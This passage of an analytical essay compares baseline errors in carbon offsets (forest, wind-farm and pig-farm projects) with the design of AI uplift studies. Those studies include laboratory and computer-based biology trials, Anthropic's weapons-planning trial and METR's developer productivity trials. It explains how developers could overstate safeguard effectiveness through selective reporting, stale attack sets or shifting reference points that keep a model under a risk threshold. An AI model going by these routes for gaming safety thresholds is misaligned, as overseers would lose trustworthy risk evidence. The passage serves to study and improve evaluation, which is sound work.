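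Of the 74 projects in the sample, 18 failed the test. They account for 31% of the credits that all 74 expect each year, or 22.4% if another 23 projects with inadequate paperwork all turn out to be additional. The classification of individual projects is less certain than the overall share. When Badgley and Chay used 2024 government energy data instead of 2021 data, nine projects changed category, but the share fell only to 27.8%. No project disclosed exactly how much of its gas the farms would use, so the researchers assumed the farms would use as much as they could. If the farms use less, the estimate is too high.

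Other choices in the study make the estimate low. A nine-farm project in Guangxi needed 3.43 million yuan a year by its own figures, and the prices and output in its paperwork imply electricity savings of over 16 million. The researchers still counted it as additional because government data implied that its farms spent only 1.86 million on energy. At least one other project included its coal savings, so developers knew how to account for them, but the rules may have been unclear about whether this was required.

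### Knowing what would have happened anyway

The pig farms' paperwork contained evidence, but the seller often knows something that isn't in any document, such as whether the company had already decided to build.

Under the Clean Development Mechanism, the offset scheme set up by the Kyoto Protocol, a wind farm developer had to show that the project's expected return would clear a benchmark with income from credits and miss it without. The scheme was weak because the developer supplied the estimates and the authorities had no reliable way to verify them. The London School of Economics reports that the scheme's board approved 98% of 666 applications for Indian wind farms.

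Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested such claims without estimating anyone's profits. They looked for pairs of Indian wind farms in the same state and year, one with credits and one without. Let V be the profit a developer would expect from a farm without credits, and R the least profit for which the developer would build it.

1. Someone built the farm without credits, so V(without) ≥ R.
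2. If the credited farm is at least as large, at least as windy and at least as close to the grid, it should be at least as profitable before any credits: V(credited) ≥ V(without).
3. Therefore V(credited) ≥ R, and someone would have built the credited farm anyway.

In 2011, for example, a developer completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, with support from the scheme. That same year, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away without support, even though the site was less windy and three miles farther from a substation. If the small farm was worth building without support, the large one should have been too.

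By this test, 257 of the 476 credited farms would have gone ahead anyway, and they accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. The test misses any farm that was profitable without credits but had no suitable neighbour for comparison, so the true number could be higher. For total avoided emissions to match the total credited, each credit for the remaining farms would have had to represent 2.12 tonnes of avoided emissions instead of one.

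The argument depends mostly on the second step. A large farm needs much more capital than a small one, and the promise of credits might have helped to raise it. Calel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among farms of similar size, with similar kinds of developer, and in the same village, and their conclusions held each time. They also calculated that a lottery would have given fewer credits to farms that didn't need them. They put much of the blame on officials. India's authorities favoured large, well-sited projects for their contribution to development, and the scheme's board had limited capacity to reject the projects it was sent. So the bias came from the officials who selected projects as well as from developers who knew their own plans.

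Chinese manufacturers are a better example of private knowledge. In *Paying to pollute* (VoxDev, 2025), Chen, Ryan and Xu studied firms that sold credits for projects such as recovering waste heat. The firms had projected that their emissions would fall by 20%, but emissions rose by 49% over four years. The researchers attribute 70% of the rise to selection, because firms on course to grow quickly were more likely to apply and to win approval. Firms know their own expansion plans, which a regulator would not learn from inspecting their boilers. The other 30% of the rise, or about 15 percentage points, came from firms using their new efficiency to produce more. Critics of offsets who blamed the scheme for the whole 49% would therefore be making a baseline error too.

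Buyers of carbon offsets, unlike customers in most markets, have little reason to complain when they get less than they paid for. A credit counts as one tonne whether or not anyone avoided a tonne of emissions, and doubtful credits tend to be cheaper. Romm and colleagues point out that nobody can test a credit for purity or strength the way they could test steel.

### Whether a baseline can be right at all

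Some critics think that talk of inflated baselines concedes too much. *The Problem is not ‘Bad Baselines’ but the Concept of Counterfactual Baselines* (Lohmann, 2016) argues that no criteria can separate additional projects from non-additional ones. Larry Lohmann, a writer and activist with the British group The Corner House, was responding to a post on the website REDD-Monitor that accused developers of fraud. He replied that the accusation was too lenient, because calling one baseline fraudulent implies that another could be honest, and that distinction is meaningless if nobody can verify any baseline. By the same reasoning, a project can't be non-additional either. Lohmann thinks that academics who expose bad baselines help to keep offsets in use, because they imply that someone could calculate good baselines.

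He is right that nobody can verify a counterfactual for a single forest, but there are still criteria for judging additionality. The wind-farm test, for example, requires no estimate of the missing outcome. It assumes only that developers don't turn down a better site than one a neighbour found worth building on. The test can only rule additionality out, since a farm that passes may still be non-additional. A few projects can be classified as additional because they earn nothing except credits, such as a flare at an abandoned coal mine. Most forest projects lie between these cases, and researchers can estimate the average error across a group of them much more reliably than they can judge any one project.

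Lohmann's own conclusion that offsets in the aggregate must be making climate change worse also needs a counterfactual, because it compares the actual world with one without offsets. He infers it after arguing that nobody can verify whether any project helps or harms the climate. If comparisons with a world without offsets are meaningless, this one is too. He could argue more modestly that the burden of proof belongs on the seller, because the buyer's emissions are certain and the seller's reduction is not.

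A narrower version of his objection is stronger. Rana, Fleischman and Sharma, in *Why carbon offsets may fail in complex systems*, use projects in Brazil and India to argue that forests and the people around them often violate the assumptions behind causal estimates. One assumption is non-interference, which means that a project doesn't affect the places used for comparison. If loggers leave a protected forest for the next valley, and that valley is the control, its extra losses will make the project look more successful than it was. Ecosystem Marketplace, which covers environmental finance, replies to sceptics that even physicists don't prove anything and only offer models that work until something better comes along. But physicists can check their models against outcomes, while a forest baseline gets that kind of check only if someone tries the same method in places without projects.

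Salzman and Weisbach (2024), in *The Additionality Double Standard*, approach the problem from public spending. Whenever a government subsidises something, it risks paying people for what they would have done anyway. A US tax credit has helped to finance about three million homes for tenants on low incomes, and no developer had to prove that it wouldn't have built them otherwise. The two law professors describe six ways in which governments deal with this:

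| Approach | Example |
|---|---|
| Accept the waste | A former US tax credit for business investment |
| Treat it as a benefit | Social Security, which has broad support partly because it also pays people who don't need it |
| Use a rough proxy for need | Medicaid's income limits |
| Demand more than one unit for each unit owed | Wetland rules that can require 20 or 30 acres of credits for 10 acres filled |
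| Enlarge the programme to allow for waste | Funding for electric-vehicle chargers |
| Require proof case by case | Unemployment insurance |

This is a good practical answer to Lohmann, because a government can run a useful programme without knowing which recipients needed the money, provided that enough of them did. But it doesn't show that the waste is small. In *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, Aspelund and Russo (2024) studied a long-running US programme that pays landowners for conservation through auctions, and found that about three-quarters of the winners at the margin would have conserved the land anyway.

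Salzman and Weisbach concede that accepting the waste would fail for offsets, because almost any forest or farm could claim to store carbon and worthless credits would fill the market. They prefer proxies, such as limiting forest projects to regions where deforestation is a serious threat. Ratios would first drive out the projects that really prevent emissions. Suppose a regulator responded to tenfold over-crediting by requiring ten credits for every tonne. A project that spends $5 to prevent a tonne of emissions would then need $50 for each tonne it offsets, while the owners of sites D and E, who spent nothing, could still sell at any price.

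The professors attribute much of the special alarm about offsets to framing, but unnecessary offsets also have different consequences from unnecessary housing subsidies. The subsidy wastes public money, while the offset also permits someone else to emit a tonne. For this reason, Calel and colleagues conclude that the scheme they studied may have raised global emissions. A programme that tolerates errors can still do good on average, but it can't guarantee that each credit cancels a tonne.

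### How far this carries over to AI developers

AI developers can gain from claiming that a safeguard works, even though they don't sell credits for the harm they prevent, because permission to release a model, a reputation for care and compliance with the law may depend on that claim. A forest developer earns more for every extra hectare, whereas an AI developer may gain most from reaching a threshold. If a company has to show that its filter stops 95% of attacks before it can release a model, going from 94% to 95% benefits it much more than going from 98% to 99%. The temptation to exaggerate would therefore be greatest near the threshold.

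Selective reporting works much like selective enrolment. If a company runs noisy tests on five useless safeguards, a couple will probably seem to help, and publishing only those results would repeat the problem in the five-site example, even if each result were reported accurately. Discretion over method includes the choice of comparison model, test prompts and graders. OpenAI's three figures for the same GPT-5 update show how much such choices can change the result, but the company published all three, so they are poor evidence of abuse. Private knowledge matters most for promises. A company that pledges to withhold a model it had already decided not to sell gives up nothing, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

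Caution can push the other way, because a company that wrongly declares a model safe may face lawsuits and public anger, and so may prefer to overstate the danger. In 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. Forest developers have much less reason to make errors that weaken their own claims. But a company that is cautious about its model isn't necessarily cautious about its safeguards, since overstating the harm the model would do without them makes them look more effective.

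Independent testers with access to a model can run the same prompts with its filter on and then off, so they don't need to find comparable cases and the developer's private knowledge matters less. But real attackers study the filter and change their approach, while the test prompts stay the same. A test with last year's attacks can therefore overstate the protection even if everyone involved is honest. The error is in Y, the harm that remains with the safeguard in place, and not in the baseline. Y is also harder to measure here than in a forest project, where satellite images show most of the logging, because a developer may never learn of the misuse that got past its filter.

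The bias in forest claims is well documented, but it is less certain how much of the over-crediting was due to incentives, since Brazil's national policies and India's officials also contributed. The case that AI developers overstate their safeguards' effects rests so far on their incentives and opportunities to do so. Documenting a bias would require comparing the effects developers have published with estimates for the same models from people with no stake in the answer. That comparison would also be needed to estimate the size of any exaggeration, since the tenfold figure for forests can't be applied to AI safeguards.

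## Uplift studies and the choice of control group

Researchers who study uplift can create their own comparison group, whereas evaluators of a forest project have to look for one. But uplift researchers still have to decide what the control group may use and what task both groups attempt, and those decisions can make the same model look dangerous or useless.

A study meant to inform a safety decision usually goes like this:

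1. The developer describes a threat. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic was concerned about people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Researchers choose a safer task to stand in for the threat, such as exam questions, a written plan or harmless laboratory work.
3. They recruit volunteers who resemble the people in the threat, and give the model to some of them, preferably at random.
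4. Graders score the results, preferably without knowing who had the model.
5. The developer compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand and decides which safeguards the model needs.

A flawlessly run trial can still mislead decision-makers if its task is much easier than a real attack, or if attackers would have help that the control group lacked.

### Differences and ratios

Let T be the average result in the arm with the model and C the average in the control arm. Researchers report uplift as a difference, T − C, or as a ratio, T/C:

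| Outcome | C | T | T − C | T/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory task (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Biology problems on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*) | about 5% | over 17% | about 12 points | about 3.5 |
| Written weapons plan, Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 25% | 42% | 17 points | 1.7 |
| Written weapons plan, Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.5 |

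The difference between the arms is almost the same for the laboratory task and the computer problems, but the ratio is nearly three times as large for the computer problems because the control arm got so few of them right.

Whether to use the difference or the ratio between two success rates depends on what else the decision-maker knows. If N people would attempt an attack, and each would succeed with probability C without the model and T with it, the model adds N × (T − C) successful attacks. A decision-maker who can estimate N therefore needs the difference, T − C. If they can estimate only how many attacks would succeed without the model, they can multiply that number by the ratio, T/C, to get how many would succeed with it. A ratio on its own is hard to interpret, since a rise from one in a million to three in a million and a rise from 20% to 60% are both threefold.

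The N in that formula is the usual reason for studying novices. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions if they could. About 300 of the 300 million people in the United States would then be in that group, but only 0.2 of the country's 200,000 or so biology PhDs. Critics of novice studies reply that experts will learn to exploit a model first, and that trained people have carried out attacks before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Both points seem right to me

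The uplift measured in novices (T − C) could stay near zero for years while a model was already helping the few experts who wanted to misuse it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The laboratory task in the table comes from the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, which compared 153 novices with and without LLMs. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before random assignment. Participants in the AI arm could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

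The researchers registered the trial publicly before it began, and registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which arm. Their main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks of the workflow. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains that the measure is this strict because a person who fails any one of those tasks can't make a virus. Registering the outcome stopped the researchers from picking a favourable one later, which matters in a trial with five tasks and dozens of steps. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from different arms together, so the staff who judged them couldn't tell which came from people with AI.

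Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This estimate uses much more of the data than the main outcome does, but it deserves somewhat less trust because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

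The main outcome was uninformative because far fewer people succeeded than the planners had expected. They assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish, or about 14 people and 31 people. On those assumptions, 75 people per arm would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The control arm's actual completion rate was about a third of the forecast.

The researchers' baseline forecast was nearly three times too high, but this didn't bias their estimate because they compared the AI arm with the observed control group, not with the forecast. In a forest project, the same error would have inflated the claimed effect. Here it left too few successes to compare. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase in completion from 6.6% to about 12% due to AI, and a 73% chance of detecting even an increase to about 17%.

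Uplift is also hard to detect when the control group does well without the model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person laboratory pilot from 2024 that found no uplift. Everyone, including the people with only the internet, did surprisingly well on basic tasks, so a model could not have added much. Planners therefore need a reasonable estimate of C before they can choose a task of useful difficulty, and experts turned out to be poor at estimating it.

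Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result:

| Group | Predicted C | Predicted T |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mostly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. Their median forecasts imply a ratio of 1.33, close to the pooled model's later estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. They may have judged fairly well how much AI helps but underestimated how hard their own work is for beginners.

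### What the null result rules out

A null result means that chance could easily have produced a gap like the one observed, but many real effects could have produced it too. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, and two fewer in the control arm, the ratio would have been 1.97 instead of 0.79.

A standard calculation from the trial's counts puts T − C between about −10 and +7 percentage points, well below the 15-point gain that the median forecasts implied. But the same forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable large numbers of novices to complete the workflow in eight weeks, but weak evidence about whether the models doubled a small chance of success.

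When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial found 25% completion with AI and 5% without. The median estimate under that scenario was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore only about double the original estimate of 0.3%, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, time and a wish to do harm.

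The result also depends on how skilled people were at using the models, as one of the trial's authors points out in a piece for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In the AI arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model see what had gone wrong. More practice might therefore raise T. The evidence is mixed, however, because participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not detectably more successful at the one task where the researchers could check.

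### Wrong advice from mid-2025 models

Some readers took the trial as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire only through practice. A team from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND tested that explanation against the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They focused on one core task. Its first step, choosing the right materials from a list, needs no manual skill, so a good model should be able to do it.

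The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of the 56 had failed at the hands-on step. But many of them had requested several items, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the right materials with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the hands-on step. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

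In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift.

That is plausible, but the recount explains why T was low, and uplift also depends on C. The internet-only arm had to choose from the same list, and 18% of its members completed the task, compared with 16% of the AI arm. As a rough best case, suppose a newer model had steered all 60 people to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, an uplift of 14 points, or about 1.8-fold. The real figure would probably be lower, because the people who chose correctly with a mediocre model may also have been more careful at the bench.

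### Much larger uplift on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. The ratio of the shares is closer to 3.5, as in the table above. That is still far above any uplift in the laboratory trial, although the two studies used similar models.

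The task explains much of the gap. Participants answered questions and wrote code, so the model could do nearly all of the work and participants could copy its answer. The models often did better alone than novices did using them. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the advice, and a single mistake can ruin days of work.

Scoring also affects how large the uplift looks. Several question sets asked participants to pick out every correct statement from a list, and the accuracy score gave no credit for a nearly right answer. On one virology set, the control arm averaged 5.1% and the AI arm 27.7%. Strict scoring pushes C towards zero, which makes any given difference look large as a ratio. The laboratory trial's main outcome was also strict, but both arms did badly on it.

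The designs also differ. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the questions in six of the eight task sets, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Another 47 people, who had technical training, did the coding and long problem-solving tasks, mostly one task each. Alternation lets researchers compare people with themselves, which removes differences in ability and yields many answers from a small group. But ten people are a small sample for claims about novices in general. Someone who learns a useful method from an LLM can also use it on a later question they answer without one, which would raise C and make uplift look smaller.

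The exception among the eight task sets, a long virology problem, suggests that the control arm's resources matter. The researchers gave everyone the published paper that described the underlying method. The control arm scored 58.2% and the AI arm 53.4%, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers suspect that providing the paper meant participants had to read a source rather than search for one. They also accidentally left out a section of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this isn't a clean test. But the result fits the idea that models help novices partly by finding the right source, and so help less when everyone already has it.

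### The planning trial behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards

In January 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Participants did planning tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, accuracy scores with GPT-4 were 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Similar trials a year later had quite different results.

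To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Experts at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

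Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but not by enough to be reassuring. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same score of 63% would have been an uplift of 2.8 times. With so few people, chance could easily produce a shift of 2.5 points. If the 13 points are a standard deviation, the average of nine people has a standard error of about four points. If they are a standard error, the uncertainty is larger.

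No model could have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of five. The control group scored 25% and no score can exceed 100%, so the ratio couldn't exceed four. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means T − C, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. A ratio threshold only makes sense for a particular range of C, and a developer learns C only by running the trial.

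Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of measures against misuse and theft of the model, to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the level of risk that calls for them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's description of this as a "precautionary and provisional action". Besides the trial, Anthropic had evidence from expert testers, who found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic usually looked for evidence that a model was safe enough for weaker protections, and here it didn't find enough.

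The laboratory trial, whose AI arm had access to Opus 4, later found at most a modest benefit. This doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because the laboratory trial tested whether people could carry out the work, while the planning trial tested whether they could work out what to do. Planning is probably where a chatbot helps most, and an attacker might hire someone else to do the bench work. But Anthropic itself calls written plans much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

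The length of the laboratory trial was also a reason to act early. The trial cost $1.9 million and kept four people busy for more than a year, according to METR, and companies released four new frontier models during it. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests, and building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing its protections while its latest model still didn't require them. Waiting for the next trial is reasonable only if the developer can tighten the safeguards later, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

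### When the control arm uses AI, or wishes it could

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. Only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews reveal little about the developers' own trials. Several of the problems the interviewees described concern the control arm.

One is contamination, which occurs when people in the control arm use AI anyway. An interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where patients who don't get the drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere. Suppose a share s of the control arm secretly uses AI and does as well as the AI arm. The control arm's average becomes (1 − s)C + sT, and the measured difference is

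T − [(1 − s)C + sT] = (1 − s)(T − C)

so contamination of 20% hides a fifth of the difference. The ratio can suffer more. With C at 5% and T at 17%, the same contamination lifts the control arm to 7.4% and cuts the ratio from 3.4 to 2.3. Even by this pessimistic formula, the occasional AI use that a few people in the laboratory trial's control arm reported would hide only about 5% of the difference.

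Researchers can reduce contamination by blocking websites, monitoring devices or letting participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty. In the computer-based study, most people who did the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist than a determined attacker would have.

Information can also spread between the arms if someone with AI passes a useful trick to a friend without it. Paskov and colleagues point out that long studies in realistic settings give people more opportunities to share or cheat, but short, tightly controlled ones provide less evidence about how people use AI in ordinary life.

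Expectations are harder to control for. In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients from knowing which group they are in, but people given a fake chatbot for eight weeks would notice. People with AI may try harder because they expect to succeed, and people without it may become discouraged. In the laboratory trial, people in the control arm grew more convinced over time that an LLM would have helped, while people who had LLMs grew less convinced that theirs had helped. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, though, so there is little sign that disappointment hurt the control arm's performance.

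Whether to remove such effects depends on the question. A researcher who wants to measure the model's abilities would want to remove them. But a real attacker would also know that they had a chatbot, and if this gave them the confidence to continue, their extra persistence would be part of the harm the model caused.

### Blocking human help

Critics object that no real attacker would accept the laboratory trial's bans on forum posts, email and messaging. Someone trying to learn laboratory skills would ask strangers on a forum or email a professor with a plausible cover story. Because the trial forbids this, both of the situations it compares hardly ever occur.

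If both arms could ask people for help and only one could use LLMs, the difference between them would still measure the effect of LLMs, because participants are randomly assigned. The critics propose this design. The usual defence of barring such help, that researchers have to isolate one factor, is therefore not quite enough.

There are better reasons for blocking human help. Some participants would find an excellent helper and others would find no one, and this variation would make a modest effect harder to detect. A helper might also consult a chatbot and pass on its answer, which would contaminate the control arm even if every participant followed the rules. Finally, researchers running a later trial could copy a list of blocked websites much more easily than they could reproduce the help participants got from strangers on a forum.

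It isn't obvious which of the two designs would show more uplift. If a helper and an LLM correct the same mistakes, people who have a helper gain little from the LLM, and a trial that blocks helpers overstates the risk. But a helper who knows some biology could notice when the LLM is wrong. Wrong advice seems to have caused many of the failures in the AI arm, so the combination might achieve much more than either alone, and a trial without helpers would then understate the risk.

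A trial with four arms could settle this by giving people neither kind of help, only the first, only the second, or both. METR notes that most of the cost of such a trial is fixed, so the extra arms need not be expensive. The number of participants is the bigger obstacle. Dividing 153 people among four arms would leave about 38 in each, and at the completion rate of the original control arm, only two or three people per arm would finish. Researchers would need several times as many volunteers or a main outcome that more novices can reach.

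## Comparison groups that change over time

A trial of AI assistance needs a control group that works without it, and people willing to do that are becoming harder to find. METR ran into this problem in two trials with software developers. Those trials measured productivity, but a safety trial could lose its control group in the same way.

In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers submitted tasks they planned to do anyway. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

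METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

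Both of the later intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than these figures suggest, because the trial missed the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

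Suppose a developer has eight tasks. Four take 10 hours with or without AI, and the other four take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. Across all eight, AI cuts the average time from 15 hours to six, a saving of 60%. If the developer leaves two of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 45%. If they leave out all four, it falls to zero. Random assignment can't correct this because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit, so the trial gives a fair estimate only for the submitted tasks.

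Some developers also didn't finish tasks that METR had assigned to the arm without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a worse problem because it makes the two arms differ. If developers mostly gave up on slow tasks, the average time without AI is too low, which makes AI look less useful than it was, even on the tasks they submitted.

METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes the pay cut did less to drive developers away than their rising expectations of AI, but pay and expectations changed at the same time, so nobody can tell how many developers would have stayed at the old rate.

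It is hard to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found a 6% time saving overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains would have been near the top of the observed range.

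TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup, including the one-hour cut-off, but 20% is not an upper limit because the missing tasks could lie well outside the range of the tasks that stayed. The developer who expected to save 18 hours out of 20, for example, was describing a 90% saving. However, developers' expectations have been badly wrong before, and METR notes that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks.

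### Replacing the missing controls

When there are too few controls, researchers can ask people to imagine working without AI. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2, depending on how the question was worded.

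The gap between speed and value comes partly from a baseline error. A researcher might use AI to build a chart in an hour that would otherwise take a week, and report a very large speedup. But without AI, the researcher might never have made the chart, and would have spent the hour on something else. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

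METR is also considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop developers from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, but it would make joining even less attractive to anyone who depends on AI. Control arms may also keep getting more expensive. The median respondent to the survey would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, although METR considers this weak evidence because the choice was hypothetical and the salaries were estimates.

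Safety trials avoid part of the problem. In the eight-week laboratory trial with novices, the researchers set the tasks, so participants couldn't hold back those where an LLM would help most. But people can still refuse to join. Those willing to risk two months without AI may be those who benefit least from it, and they would use it poorly if randomly assigned to the AI arm. The trial would then underestimate T, the success rate with the model, and make a dangerous model look safer than it is, whereas the same error in a productivity study only hides a benefit.

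Trials can also overestimate uplift. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Someone who has relied on chatbots for years may be worse at searching the internet than a similar person was before chatbots existed. A control arm of such people would score too low, so the trial would exaggerate uplift over a world without AI. Researchers therefore can't assume that a shrinking pool of controls always makes their estimates too small.

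People's skill with AI changes too. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people can use a model today with how well they would use it after a few years of practice. A trial measures current skill, but a company about to release a model also needs to know how skilled people would become, particularly if it can't take the model back.

### Ten per cent at a time

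Even with a perfect control arm, a developer releasing a series of models has to decide what to compare each new model's results with. The obvious candidates are no AI, the developer's previous model, and the best model already public.

In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 attempts at some dangerous task succeed without AI. A company then releases five models, each of which raises the number of successes by 10% over the one before:

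| Release | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Increase over previous release | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | | |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

After n releases that each add a share g, the total increase is (1 + g)ⁿ − 1, which for five steps of 10% is 61%. Suppose the company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that adds 25%. It must apply them at the third release if it compares each model with no AI, but never if it compares each model with the previous one. If a rival has already published a model that allows 155 successes, the company can describe its fifth release as adding only 4%.

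Small steps are also hard to detect. The laboratory trial would probably have missed even a near doubling of the completion rate, so a trial of that size would usually miss a 10% rise. A company could run five such trials, honestly report no significant difference each time, and still end up with a model that raises the success rate by more than half.

Paskov and colleagues quote an interviewee who described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point shifts so gradually that nobody notices how much absolute capability has changed. They also warn about old reference points, because a comparison with the tools of several years ago may no longer reflect a choice anyone faces. Their interviewees recommended that researchers state which technology the model is displacing and choose the reference point to suit the decision.

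Anthropic had to choose between a counterfactual and a historical baseline when it defined how much AI would have to speed up AI research to count as a new level of danger. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace because the easy ideas had run out, but AI tools doubled it back to normal. Research would then be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than in the past. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) clarified that this case would not cross the company's threshold. Anthropic wants to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady pace gives little sign of one. That reason is sensible, but it means a company could stay under the threshold while AI did a large and growing share of the work.

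### Three reference points in one system card

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic uses a fixed baseline. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026, measures uplift against what people could do with the tools available in 2023.

A fixed date prevents the compounding problem, but it has the same drawback as the old deforestation rates that gave Brazilian forest projects credit for a national decline. A comparison with 2023 attributes to Mythos Preview everything AI has added since then, including help people could already get from other models. The comparison is useful for estimating how much more dangerous AI has made the world, but not what this particular release would change.

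The card also describes a trial that allows several comparisons. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, each enough to make the whole procedure fail.

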